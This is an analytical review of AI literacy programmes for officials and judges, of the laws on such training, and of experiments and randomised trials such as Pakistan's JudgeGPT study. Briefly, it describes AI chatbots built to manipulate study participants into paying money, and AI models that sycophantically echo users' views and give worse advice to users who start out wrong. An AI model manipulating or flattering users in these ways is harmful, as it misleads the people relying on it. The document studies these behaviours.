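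Participants also train a simple image program to tell squares, circles and triangles apart. In another exercise, they rate job applicants with a method based on a company's existing employees, which reproduces the company's biases. In the remaining two, they sort tasks such as playing chess by how hard they are for people and for AI, and discuss how criminals and others could misuse leaked health records.

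Three young male politicians, aged 15 to 17, tried the workshop and gave interviews afterwards. One said he had seen how the pictures he gave the program affected its output, which is correct. Another said that people on his side of politics often dismiss bias in AI, and that the workshop helped explain where it comes from.

Hopsø and Svanæs conclude that the workshop enabled participants to achieve its 22 intended outcomes. Three interviews can't establish that, especially as nobody tested the participants beforehand. Hopsø and Svanæs acknowledge the tiny sample and possible researcher bias, and treat the workshop as a pilot. The interviews do suggest that people with no technical training can grasp the link between data and behaviour in an afternoon. None of the exercises involves a large language model or a safety test, so MPs would need to learn more before they could question a developer's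 claims.

### Which courses cover training, benchmarks, trends and wording

The table compares the programmes' published descriptions on four subjects that matter for oversight. "Partly" means a programme touches on the subject without teaching a method for it. "Not listed" means the description doesn't mention the subject, although a teacher might still cover it.

| Programme | How models are trained | How to question a benchmark | How to read capability trends | How to avoid human-like descriptions |
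|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford boot camps | Partly | Not listed | Partly | Not listed |
| Stanford's series for government employees | Yes | Not listed | Partly | Not listed |
| CEPEJ's model curriculum | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| AI Literacy for Courts | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Government AI Campus | Partly | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Austrian parliament | Partly | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
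| European Seminar | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Norwegian workshop | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Partly |

The most common topic in these courses is how AI works. Only the European Seminar clearly teaches people to question test results, and no programme clearly teaches them to interpret a trend. Stanford HAI promises "latest trends", and CEPEJ lists the possible development of new technologies, but hearing about recent progress doesn't teach people what a doubling time implies for a bill that takes two years.

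Not every official needs all four subjects. A trial judge rarely has to forecast AI progress, so CEPEJ's material on error and reliability is probably more useful to her than a lesson on programming benchmarks. The gaps matter more for legislators and regulators, who set thresholds and read developers' test reports. Avoiding human-like descriptions may be the least urgent of the four, because the wording had little effect in experiments.

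### The results that programmes report

| Programme | Audience | Length | Teachers or designers | Organisers and known backers | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's congressional boot camp | House and Senate staff | Three days | Stanford academics | Stanford | Contacts across party lines |
| Stanford's California boot camp | State policymakers | One day | Stanford academics | Three Stanford institutes | 35 attended |
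| CEPEJ's model curriculum | Judges | Set by each country | Judges and computer scientists | Council of Europe | None yet |
| AI Literacy for Courts | Judges and court staff | Self-paced | A joint working group | NCSC and Thomson Reuters Institute | None listed |
| Government AI Campus | Public servants | Self-paced | Academics and government experts | Apolitical, Google.org, Rockefeller Foundation | 62,000 enrolled; 8.6 out of 10 for likelihood to recommend |
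| Austrian parliament | Parliamentary staff | Not stated | In-house team | The parliament | More than two thirds completed basic training |
| European Seminar | Legal, governance and risk professionals | Five days | Led by the organisers | ML4Good and EquiStamp | 19 attended |
| Norwegian workshop | Young politicians | Three hours | Two university researchers | Norwegian University of Science and Technology | Three favourable interviews |

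Most of these figures count people. Stanford HAI also reports more than 10,000 registrations over three years for its government series. These counts show that officials want training and that organisers can reach them, but someone can register for an online course and never open it. Apolitical's headline figure of 100,000 public servants includes visitors to its website. Its best completion figure comes from the United Arab Emirates, which made the introductory course compulsory for more than 54,000 federal employees. Two months after the launch, 50.5% of those enrolled had finished.

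The score of 8.6 out of 10 measures participants' reaction to the courses. It may be too high if people who disliked the courses dropped out before rating them. Apolitical also reports stories of individual officials. A Belgian manager says that his colleagues now bring him ideas, such as an AI search tool for government services. This change in behaviour may be valuable, but it is about adopting AI rather than overseeing it.

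Another story shows how a programme can wrongly count optimism about AI as success. Edward Kipkalya, who took the fundamentals course in Kenya, shared what he had learned with young public servants, many of whom feared that AI would take over their roles. Apolitical reports that by the end 40% had changed their view and saw AI as a way to create jobs and improve services, though a quotation in the heading puts the share at half or more. Some of their fears may have been reasonable, and becoming more optimistic doesn't necessarily make someone a better judge of AI.

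Confidence is also weak evidence that training works. Apolitical cites trials of AI tools with more than 25,000 public servants in Britain and Australia that found training was associated with higher confidence. But people who were already confident may have been more eager to attend the training, and higher confidence isn't always an improvement.

The European Judicial Training Network goes further than most organisers by asking judges the same multiple-choice questions at the start and end of a course. CEPEJ lists 11 examples of these questions from 2024 and 2025. Five ask about opinions or habits, such as the judge's reaction to the growing importance of AI. Another five are about data protection or other law. Only one is technical, and it asks what "explainable" AI is. Judges could improve on the six factual questions by remembering what the teacher said an hour earlier, and none of the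 11 asks them to assess a claim they haven't seen before.

Austria's Konrath said that staff raised more questions after the parliament combined its training in AI, data protection and information security. This could be a sign of progress if staff had begun to notice problems they used to miss, but the course may also have confused them. To find out, someone could record the questions and have an expert rate their quality without knowing when each was asked.

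Zambia, unusually, surveyed its MPs and staff before training them, so it could repeat the survey later. But the figures it published are self-ratings. None of the results in the table compares participants with similar officials who hadn't taken the course. Such comparisons are very rare, apart from some randomised trials in Pakistan.

### What the law requires

In 2026, EU legislators weakened the AI Act's duty to promote AI literacy. The original wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 4*, required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now requires them only to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and states that they needn't guarantee any particular level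 for any individual.

The European Union said it made the change because a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies. Those reasons are fair for a small business that uses a chatbot to answer emails, but less convincing for a ministry. The change took effect on 27 July. CEPEJ's curriculum, adopted less than six weeks earlier, still cites the old wording, which shows how quickly course material on AI goes out of date.

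*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says organisations don't have to use a standard course, obtain certificates or appoint an AI officer. It recommends keeping records and checking whether the training met its aims. It also warns that poor AI literacy could count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed. An employer that wants to do the minimum could probably offer a short online course and keep a list of who took it.

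For oversight, the bigger limitation is that Article 4 covers only people who operate or use AI systems on an organisation's behalf. A court that gives its judges an AI assistant has to support their AI literacy, but the duty doesn't cover regulators for reading a developer's safety report or legislators for drafting a new threshold. The Council of Europe's convention on AI comes closer, because it mentions "specific expert skills" for those responsible for identifying and assessing AI risks, but it only commits governments to encourage and promote such skills.

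In the United States, the AI Training Act of 2022 requires the White House budget office to provide AI training for federal employees who buy, manage or test technology. The act is better designed for oversight than Article 4 in one respect, because it specifies the subjects: how AI works, its benefits and risks, ways to reduce the risks, and future trends. It also requires an update at least every two years, which may not be often enough at the recent pace of progress. The government has to measure participation and collect feedback, but it doesn't have to measure what anyone learned. The act doesn't require employees to attend, and it doesn't cover Congress or the courts.

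No US state court system is known to require AI training for its judges. Law360 reports that California's Judicial Council ordered the state's trial courts to adopt policies on generative AI but offers no training itself, and that four county courts (Contra Costa, Calaveras, San Francisco and Santa Clara) chose to make training compulsory. Ethics authorities in Michigan and West Virginia have said that judges must keep up with new technology, but this leaves each judge to decide how.

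Compulsory training takes up judges' time, and courts in many places already have backlogs. Michele Neitz, who founded a centre for law and technology at San Francisco Law School, thinks a lack of training is unfair to the people whose cases judges hear, but also told Law360 that making it mandatory is "asking a lot of judges". Without evidence that a particular course improves decisions, a legislature would have trouble showing that the course was worth the time.

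### Funding by AI companies

Companies that sell AI back some of the largest programmes. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, and the Rockefeller Foundation support the Government AI Campus. The Thomson Reuters Institute belongs to the company that owns Westlaw, whose AI research feature was the tool federal judges had used most. Industry leaders also spoke at a Stanford boot camp for legislative aides. UC Law SF's *LexLab Program Prepares Lawyers for the Frontlines of AI Policy and Practice* (2026) reports that organisers recruited speakers from across the industry for a course aimed at practising lawyers.

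An accurate course can still favor its sponsor through what it emphasizes. If the teacher spends three hours on saving time with AI and ten minutes on how safety tests fail, officials will leave more willing to buy AI but no better at questioning its sellers. Apolitical begins the summary of its report with a forecast of $1.75 trillion a year in productivity gains and lists public servants' optimism among its main findings. Google opposed California's SB 1047, so it has an interest in what officials think about regulation as well as in what they buy.

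But company money may not explain this emphasis. The French and Austrian parliaments run their own programmes and also mostly teach safe use. Far more officials signed up for events on AI tools than for the one on regulation. Company support has also helped make training free in 11 languages, which few governments would have paid for. People who build or test models can explain how the work is done in practice, which many academics can't.

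None of the programmes appears to have published a direct reply to the objection about funding. Stanford's closest response is a remark by Mykel Kochenderfer, who teaches at the congressional boot camp, that new ideas need "collaboration between government, industry, and academia". Apolitical could reply that academics helped write its courses and that a researcher then at the Oxford Internet Institute reviewed the introductory one. Academic reviewers are good at catching errors but less likely to object that a course omits benchmarks.

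Organisers without a product to sell can have an agenda too. Hernandez hopes the market will choose suppliers with the strongest incentives towards safety, and deliberately recruited people who had little previous contact with the AI safety movement. A course with that aim might teach participants to doubt reassuring claims more readily than alarming ones. CEPEJ says the judiciary should supervise its own training even where a ministry runs the courts' technology, which partly addresses the problem for judges. Neitz told Law360 that she founded her centre partly because judges lacked neutral, academic-style training.

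Researchers could test whether company funding affects officials' judgment by randomly assigning them to a company-funded course or an independent one. Both groups would then judge sound and unsound claims from the sponsor, its competitors and its critics. If officials who took the company-funded course accepted more of the sponsor's unsound claims but judged the other claims as well as the independent group did, that would be strong evidence of the sponsor's influence.

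## Experiments on whether AI lessons improve people's judgement

Researchers have mostly tested AI lessons on people who aren't officials, such as paid volunteers and students. The experiments usually study how people rely on AI advice. Participants answer a question, see an AI system's advice and decide whether to change their answer. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Researchers rarely ask participants to judge claims about AI.

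Some studies record only how often people switch to the AI's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes this from relying on advice appropriately. Someone who never switches avoids all of the AI's mistakes but also gets no help from it. If people switch less after a lesson, they may have learned something about AI, or they may only have become more suspicious, like the official who accepted fewer claims of both kinds.

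### Lessons about how AI works and where it fails

*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) examined whether teaching lay people about machine learning changed how they relied on a model. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested a tutorial that showed people that AI advice can be wrong. It had no overall effect on reliance across 249 participants, but the effect differed with how people had rated their own ability. Those who had overrated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately after the tutorial, while it seemed to harm those who had underrated themselves. A course for judges built around AI failures, like the written case studies in the Council of Europe's curriculum, might also help some judges and harm others.

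Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a more active lesson in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. They randomly assigned 274 US adults to take the lesson or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. For about 15 minutes, those taking the lesson played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a text, imitated example answers, and chose between pairs of answers to earn a reward. The lesson also included examples of manipulative messages and explained how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

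Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to influence them. Some had one that asked for a donation to Save the Children, some had one that tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, and others used a hotel-booking chatbot that promoted "featured" hotels. They all knew they wouldn't lose real money.

People who had done the role-play rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70 on average, compared with 51.4 in the video group. This moderate difference shows only that they felt more knowledgeable. Their odds of being persuaded by a chatbot were 42% lower, but a 42% cut in odds is a smaller cut in probability. In the video group, the chatbot with no cause got a payment from 32.4% of the people it approached, and cutting those odds by 42% would bring the share down to about 22%. The estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to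 65%.

People who took the lesson were persuaded less in all three situations, whereas a discerning person would refuse the scam but might still give to the charity. Fan and colleagues accept that the lesson built a general resistance to both manipulation and legitimate persuasion. The study had only about 45 people per group in each situation, too few to show reliably whether the lesson worked better against the scam.

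Fan and colleagues see some signs of discernment. Among people who paid, those who had done the role-play gave more to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the scam ($43 against $61). But these figures leave out everyone who refused to pay, so the two groups may no longer be comparable. The role-play group also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful. It isn't clear that this was good judgement, because the chatbot was steering people towards particular hotels and, according to Fan and colleagues, used biased information more often than the scam did.

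The lesson probably didn't work by raising AI literacy, because people who rated their own literacy higher were no harder to persuade. The examples of manipulation may have made participants more wary, in which case a one-page warning might have worked as well. To find out, researchers would need a third group that saw only the warning. They would also need to test people again later, since Fan and colleagues measured everything in one sitting.

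Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups, including the one that watched the history video. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, cite evidence that AI literacy tends to lower trust in systems whose workings people can't see. They argue that teachers should aim explicitly for trust that matches what a system can do. This is the right aim, but they argue for their teaching method without reporting a trial of it.

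### Quiz gains that did not carry over to a broader test

People who take a course may learn little beyond the answers to its quizzes. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) followed two groups of 13 trainees through a six-week robotics programme for the US Navy. The first group had five people from the Navy and eight from community colleges. The programme included six units on using AI, which covered subjects such as data quality, bias, and how to work out why a system has failed.

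Trainees took the same quiz before and after each unit, and their scores rose significantly. They also took a broader test of AI literacy before and after the programme, but neither group improved significantly on it. No untrained group took the tests for comparison, so the quiz gains may come partly from seeing the same questions again.

A study with 13 people can easily miss a real improvement, so these results don't show that the units failed. The paper is also unclear about how many people in the first group took the final test, giving 3 in the text and 12 in a table.

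The literacy test also had faults. The first version was scored as if people were better than AI at proving mathematical theorems and understanding irony, so a trainee who knew more about current AI could have lost marks. Bogart and colleagues replaced many of the questions for the second group, but scores still didn't rise significantly. On questions about handling data, trainees did significantly worse after the training, perhaps because it had taught them the skills but not the terminology.

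A third test looked more promising. Trainees read about situations such as a model that has to learn to predict landing-gear failures from engineers' vague reports, and had to say what would go wrong. Those who did well also tended to do well at the practical task of training a program to recognise objects. The correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for the literacy test, though only ten people had completed everything. Trainees took the third test only once, after the training, so the results can't show that they had learned anything. A similar test would still be useful for officials, who could read part of a company's safety report and say what evidence is missing.

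### Better calibration without better discrimination

One experiment shows that people can become better calibrated without getting better at telling cases apart. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026), 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI model's prediction after each. Finally, they took a test with no help.

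The model was right about 94% of the time. Three groups of participants saw its predictions in different forms. The first saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. The second saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

The first group's average calibration error, on a scale where 0 is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' errors hardly changed. All three groups became about three or four percentage points more accurate. The first group became slightly better at distinguishing the two kinds of cell, but its improvement was not clearly greater than the others'.

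These figures imply that the first group's Brier score fell from about 0.255, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, to about 0.22. Most of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers overall. Participants had picked up the model's caution but hadn't learned which cells deserved more of it. An official might similarly learn to say "70%" instead of "95%" about every safety claim. This would help if she had been overconfident, but if she had been too hesitant, the same cautious example would probably make her calibration worse.

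The final test came in the same session, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted until the next day. The study also doesn't show that the method would work for written arguments, which vary in many more ways than images of cells.

### Whether a little knowledge makes judgement worse

If a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident, a short course could lead a sensibly cautious official to trust AI too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for this pattern among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

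Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's "AI background", which combined two quiz questions with familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the least background switched their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with more background and dropped to 16% at the top of the scale.

This finding is only a weak reason to worry about beginners' courses. Horowitz and Kahn measured people's existing AI background and didn't assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with different scores may also have differed in other ways. Switching wasn't necessarily a mistake either, because the advice was often right. Among people who had done badly in practice rounds, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that those with more background were better at telling good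 advice from bad, however often they switched.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Switching peaked at about the average level of background in the raw data, but the fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42 out of 1, higher than at least three quarters of participants scored. The 16% figure appears to be for a perfect score, but the highest actual score was 0.86. At that score, the curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background.

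Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, whose job will be to make such decisions. They compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the researchers counted only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

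The cadets didn't seem to become more suspicious of good advice in exchange. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice 44.4% of the time and the public 45.1%. But these figures probably overstate how often people wrongly rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they switched to it, and the number of rounds suggests that they included rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, someone who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected the AI's advice.

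Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but they say they can't prove it. The Army selects its cadets, and they had good reason to take the task seriously. They also identified 77% of aircraft correctly during practice, compared with 52% for the public, which is little better than guessing. That gap didn't account for the difference in the adjusted results, but the groups may have differed in other ways, and the surveys were three years apart.

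AI background did not predict errors in this study. However, the analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall in errors as background increased, so it couldn't have detected a peak in the middle and doesn't show whether beginners do worse.

Knowledge of the subject may matter more than knowledge of AI. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, gave 50 computing students 14 programming problems with AI advice, which was deliberately wrong for six. Students who rated their own programming knowledge higher were better at choosing which advice to follow (a correlation of 0.37) and less likely to reject good advice (−0.44). Self-rated AI literacy was not significantly related to any kind of reliance. A study of 50 people will miss weak relationships, and none of these correlations shows that teaching programming would help.

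These studies don't justify cancelling beginners' courses, since nobody has shown that a little knowledge of AI makes people's judgement worse. But course organisers can't assume it improves judgement either, and they could learn a lot by testing participants on both good and bad AI advice.

### Alternatives to lessons

People sometimes follow bad advice even when they have what they need to reject it. In experiments described in *Misplaced Trust* (2020), participants followed wrong recommendations although they could usually do the task without help, saw that the system's confidence in its recommendation was very low, and had the expertise to understand this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that people may also accept AI output to avoid responsibility for a decision. Teaching officials about neural networks won't fix that, but requiring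 them to sign the decision and give their own reasons might.

A more direct approach is to make people think before they can accept the AI's answer, which researchers call "cognitive forcing". Pitts and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs encourage people to question AI output and verify it independently. A regulator's office could require staff to read a company's test results and write down a verdict before they see the company's own conclusion. This requirement would apply to every report, whereas staff may forget what they learned in a course.

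However, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested several ways to improve people's reliance on language models, reports that reducing over-reliance can increase under-reliance. A person who has committed to a verdict may defend it against good evidence. An office that introduced the requirement would therefore need to check how often its staff rejected sound claims as well as how often they accepted unsound ones.

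Immediately telling people only whether they were right has a poor record of improving calibration. In the blood-cell experiment, participants still gave far too many extreme answers while getting feedback on every cell. The study also cites earlier work in which such feedback did not help. Officials seldom get even this feedback, because it may take years to learn whether a safety claim was sound. A course could use old claims whose outcomes experts now know, and a teacher could explain which evidence should have made participants more or less confident.

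The three questions in Stanford HAI's guide to AI claims would fit on a card, but no well-known trial seems to have tested whether a checklist like that helps people judge claims about AI. It might remind a busy official to ask how many times the testers tried to bring out a dangerous ability, but she might then accept any number without asking whether it was high enough. Researchers could give the card to a randomly chosen half of a group of officials and compare both halves' verdicts on the same set of sound and unsound claims.

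AI models often adapt their answers to what the user already believes, which is a problem for officials who use them to check their thinking. In an experiment reported in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People who started with worse rankings got worse advice. Some participants then had training in writing prompts that stop the AI from adapting to their views, while others had general training in prompting. The targeted training improved the AI's advice by making it copy fewer of the user's mistakes, but some errors still got through. We can't tell from the study whether people became better at recognising bad advice. An agency could avoid part of the problem by having the AI analyse a document before the official enters her own opinion.

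### Which results carry over to officials

These experiments are most relevant to officials who use AI tools themselves. A judge whose research tool misstates what a case decided is in much the same position as a student whose AI assistant writes faulty code. Her knowledge of the law may protect her better than a lesson on how language models work, if she reads the case. Making her form a view before she sees the AI's summary could also help, but courts with long backlogs may not have time for this.

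A regulator reading a safety report has a different task. The claim she is judging comes from a company with an interest in her verdict, and there is no known correct answer to check it against. She may have weeks to decide and colleagues to consult, whereas the people identifying aircraft had seconds and worked alone. The rates of over-reliance in those experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how often regulators accept bad claims.

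The general resistance that Fan and colleagues found could plausibly appear among officials too. A course full of AI failures gives people reasons for doubt, which they can apply to sound claims as easily as to unsound ones. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over, because participants risked nothing by refusing to pay a chatbot imaginary money, while a regulator who challenges a large company may have to defend her decision in court.

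The West Point cadets resemble officials more than the other participants do, because they expect to answer for their decisions. Their results give some hope that professional training can reduce over-reliance on AI without making people reject all of its output. But the cadets had spent years at a military academy, so the comparison can't show what a three-day boot camp would achieve.

The blood-cell experiment is the hardest to apply because its participants made 380 judgements, typically in under an hour, and a regulator might not see that many safety reports in her career. Researchers tested people either in the same session as the lesson or at the end of the training. This is a problem for every kind of official, because one who takes a course in January may not have to judge a safety claim until June. No one has measured how much of the benefit would be left by then.

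## Randomised trials of AI training for officials and judges

Two trials in Pakistan randomly assigned officials to different kinds of AI training and then looked at what they did at work. The trials are the best evidence so far that AI courses change officials' behaviour. Neither trial tested whether officials became better at judging claims about AI.

### Workshops on AI's benefits and harms

*Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021), registered in October 2021, describes a planned trial with 300 senior officials, whom it calls deputy ministers. A computer would assign 100 of them to a workshop on the benefits of AI for policymaking, 100 to a workshop on its potential harms, and 100 to no training. The workshops would take place over two days that November. The researchers planned to ask the officials how useful they thought AI was for policy and to use government records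 to measure what they decided. A lottery for books was meant to separate the effect of the training from that of the officials' own interest in it.

*AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports that AI workshops made officials more willing to adopt AI and led them to allocate more money to digitisation. Sessions of what the paper calls "AI fairness activism" reduced both. The AI workshops also raised the ratings citizens gave civil servants' efforts on an online platform, particularly for land disputes, while the fairness sessions lowered them.

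The design seems to have changed after the trial was registered. The 2024 paper describes "cross-randomizing" officials into the fairness sessions, which normally means assigning them by a second, separate draw, so that some officials attend both kinds of training, some one and some neither. Under the registered plan, nobody would have attended both, and a reduction in the harms group's digitisation spending would have meant that it spent less than untrained officials. In a crossed design, "reduced" may mean only that the fairness sessions cancelled part of the first workshop's effect. The citizens' ratings were also not among the registered outcomes, and adding outcomes later gives researchers more chances to find one that changed by luck.

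The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. A trial with 100 officials in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, which would move the average official past roughly 65% of the untrained group. It would often miss smaller effects.

If the funding result holds up, it is rare evidence that a course changed what officials did at work. But it doesn't show that they made better decisions, because the extra digitisation projects an official approves may be good or bad. Someone who thinks Pakistan's government spends too little on technology would call the first workshop a success and the second harmful, while someone who thinks officials buy systems without checking them would say the opposite. The funding figures are consistent with both views, so settling the question would have required experts to rate the projects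 without knowing who had approved them.

The citizens' ratings come closer to measuring results, but people can rate only what they notice. A landowner will notice if an official settles a dispute faster, but is much less likely to know that the official rejected a system that would have treated other landowners unfairly.

The trial also strengthens the concern about who funds courses, because it suggests that what a short workshop emphasises can change how officials spend public money.

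### The JudgeGPT trial

The second trial, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), was much larger. It included 1,559 volunteer judges, about half of all the judges in Pakistan's trial courts. The researchers worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches 128,292 court rulings and 943 statutes, gives the ten best-matching passages to the model, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

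Every judge took a course of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks. The "targeted" course taught judges to use JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and to check its answers against the sources. The "generic" course covered technology and law, including machine learning and AI bias, but did not teach judges to use JudgeGPT.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Dates of course |
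|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 487 | Yes | Targeted | March–April 2024 |
| Second wave | 492 | Yes | Targeted | September–October 2024 |
| Third wave | 218 | Yes | Targeted | February–April 2025 |
| Access with generic course | 180 | Yes | Generic | February–April 2025 |
| Control | 182 | No | Generic | February–April 2025 |

The groups come from two separate draws, although the paper describes this as one trial with three arms. In the original registration, *Courts of Tomorrow*, Ash and Mehmood (2024) planned for about 800 judges, half of whom would wait eight months for the same course. The plan did not include the generic course. According to an October 2024 design document, also called *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), the first draw divided 979 judges between the first two waves. Interest in JudgeGPT then brought in another 580, and a second draw divided them among the other three groups.

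None of the first 979 judges could have ended up in the control group, so when Mehmood and colleagues compare all 1,197 judges who took the targeted course with the control group, they are mostly comparing early volunteers with late ones. Before training, the early volunteers rated their workload at about 6.5 out of 10 and their confidence in legal research at 6.7, compared with averages of about 6.1 and 6.2 in the later groups. Only the comparison within the third round of courses is both fully randomised and simultaneous.

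### What training changed about judges' use of AI

The clearest result is that judges who learned to use JudgeGPT used it more. Forty weeks after getting access, judges from the targeted course had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, compared with fewer than 50 for those from the generic course. Mehmood and colleagues emphasise this fourfold difference. The gap in total prompts is larger, but the first wave had almost a year longer to use JudgeGPT, so the 40-week comparison is fairer.

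Combined use across all groups later fell. In March 2025, 692 of 1,326 account holders logged in at least once, but by May 2026, 234 of 1,531 did. Some judges may have moved to newer chatbots, because the tool, built on GPT-4, was well out of date by then.

In a survey about three months after the course, 55% of the control group said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once a week, although they had no access to JudgeGPT. The figure was about 13 percentage points higher among judges who had taken the targeted course. When Mehmood and colleagues counted only the third wave, the difference was about 8 points, with a margin of error of plus or minus 13 points. That comparison may understate the effect of the full programme, because 71 of the 218 judges in the third wave never received accounts because they did not complete a compulsory survey.

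Judges with access to JudgeGPT also supported the use of AI in their work slightly more, by about 0.22 points on a four-point scale. Using the tool may have made them more favourable to AI, but the increase was practically the same whether or not they had taken the targeted course.

Many judges didn't answer the follow-up survey. The paper's tables include 73% of the judges assigned to the targeted course, but only 53% of those given access and the generic course, and 58% of the control group. If enthusiasts were more likely to reply, the groups who replied may no longer be comparable. To account for this, Mehmood and colleagues removed the surplus replies from the targeted group, first as if they had all come from the keenest users and then as if they had come from the least keen. The effect on weekly use could then be anywhere from 2 to 32 percentage points. So the targeted course probably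 increased use, but we can't tell from the survey by how much.

The chat records are more informative because they show what judges asked for. On average, about 40% of a judge's conversations included general legal questions, such as what a legal term means. Judges also asked the tool to improve their writing, draft new text and find earlier cases. In about one prompt in five, judges asked it to do a substantial part of their own work, for example by giving the facts of a case and asking who should win.

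Judges from the targeted course used a larger share of their conversations to improve or summarise text, and a smaller share for open-ended legal questions, as their teachers had recommended. A judge who pastes in a ruling and asks for a summary can check the summary against the ruling. If she asks a general question about the law, she has to do much of the research herself to check the answer, and the model is more likely to invent something.

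But a smaller share of open-ended questions can still mean more of them. Suppose they made up half of 50 prompts from a judge on the generic course and 40% of 200 prompts from a judge on the targeted course. The first judge would have asked 25 open-ended questions and the second 80. Training that lowers the risk per question can therefore expose a court to more mistakes if it also leads judges to use the tool much more.

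### Did the courts resolve more cases?

The figure most likely to reach other governments is a 6.3% rise in resolved cases. Pakistan's yearly statistics report cases by district and not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues couldn't simply compare trained judges with untrained ones. For each of 118 districts, they divided the number of judges in the first wave by the total number of judges there in 2023. They then checked whether districts with a higher share saw cases rise more in 2024 than in the three previous years. In simplified form, with the controls left out, the model is:

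cases in district i in year t = district average + national change in year t + β × (share of judges in the first wave × 1 if the year is 2024)

The estimate of β was about 9,239 cases. In the median district, 20% of judges were in the first wave, so the estimated gain was 0.2 × 9,239 = 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average of 29,201 cases per district.

This estimate does not compare targeted training with generic training, because it uses data up to the end of 2024 and the generic courses began in February 2025. The first wave received the tool and the training together, so either could have caused any gain.

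The share of a district's judges in the first wave also depends partly on which judges volunteered. If ten of a district's 20 judges signed up early, chance would have put about five of them in the first wave. If nobody signed up, the district's share was zero. The draw didn't randomise enthusiasm for AI, and a district with keen judges may also have had court leaders who were already clearing its backlog. The district averages in the model remove permanent differences between districts but not differences in how fast they were improving. A better comparison would be between districts with equal numbers of volunteers, where only chance decided how many went first.

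Cases resolved nationally fell from 3.7 million in 2021 to 1.8 million in 2022, then rose by half between 2023 and 2024. The model accounts for the national change by subtracting the same number of cases from every district. If a small district grows from 10,000 cases to 15,000 and a large one from 60,000 to 90,000, both have grown by half, but the large one appears to have done better by 25,000 cases. If large districts had slightly more judges in the first wave, the estimated effect of JudgeGPT would include some of those districts' ordinary growth. Analysing percentage growth would largely avoid this.

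The paper's summary table also gives the share of trained judges a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, without explaining how a share could be higher than 1. The mistake may be only in the table, but if the analysis used the same values, a few districts could have produced most of the result.

The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that each judge with JudgeGPT would resolve about 38.5 more cases a month, 33% more than the usual 115. From March to August 2024, when only the first wave and a few testers had accounts, each account averaged about ten conversations a month. To account for this gain, each conversation would have had to produce nearly four extra resolved cases. One good answer might help with several similar cases, and the course may have taught habits that save time without the tool. But most of these conversations were short, and in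 many the user only asked for an explanation of the law.

Mehmood and colleagues checked their result in several ways. Districts with more trained judges hadn't differed significantly from the others beforehand on measures such as caseload. The estimate stayed positive whichever region they left out, and it was far larger than the estimates they got when they randomly reassigned the treatment 1,000 times. Judges with JudgeGPT didn't report working longer hours, so extra effort is a less likely explanation. These checks make it unlikely that the result is due to chance, but they don't remove the problems with volunteering and district size. It is reasonable to think that JudgeGPT helped courts resolve more cases, but the 6.3% estimate is too uncertain to plan a budget around.

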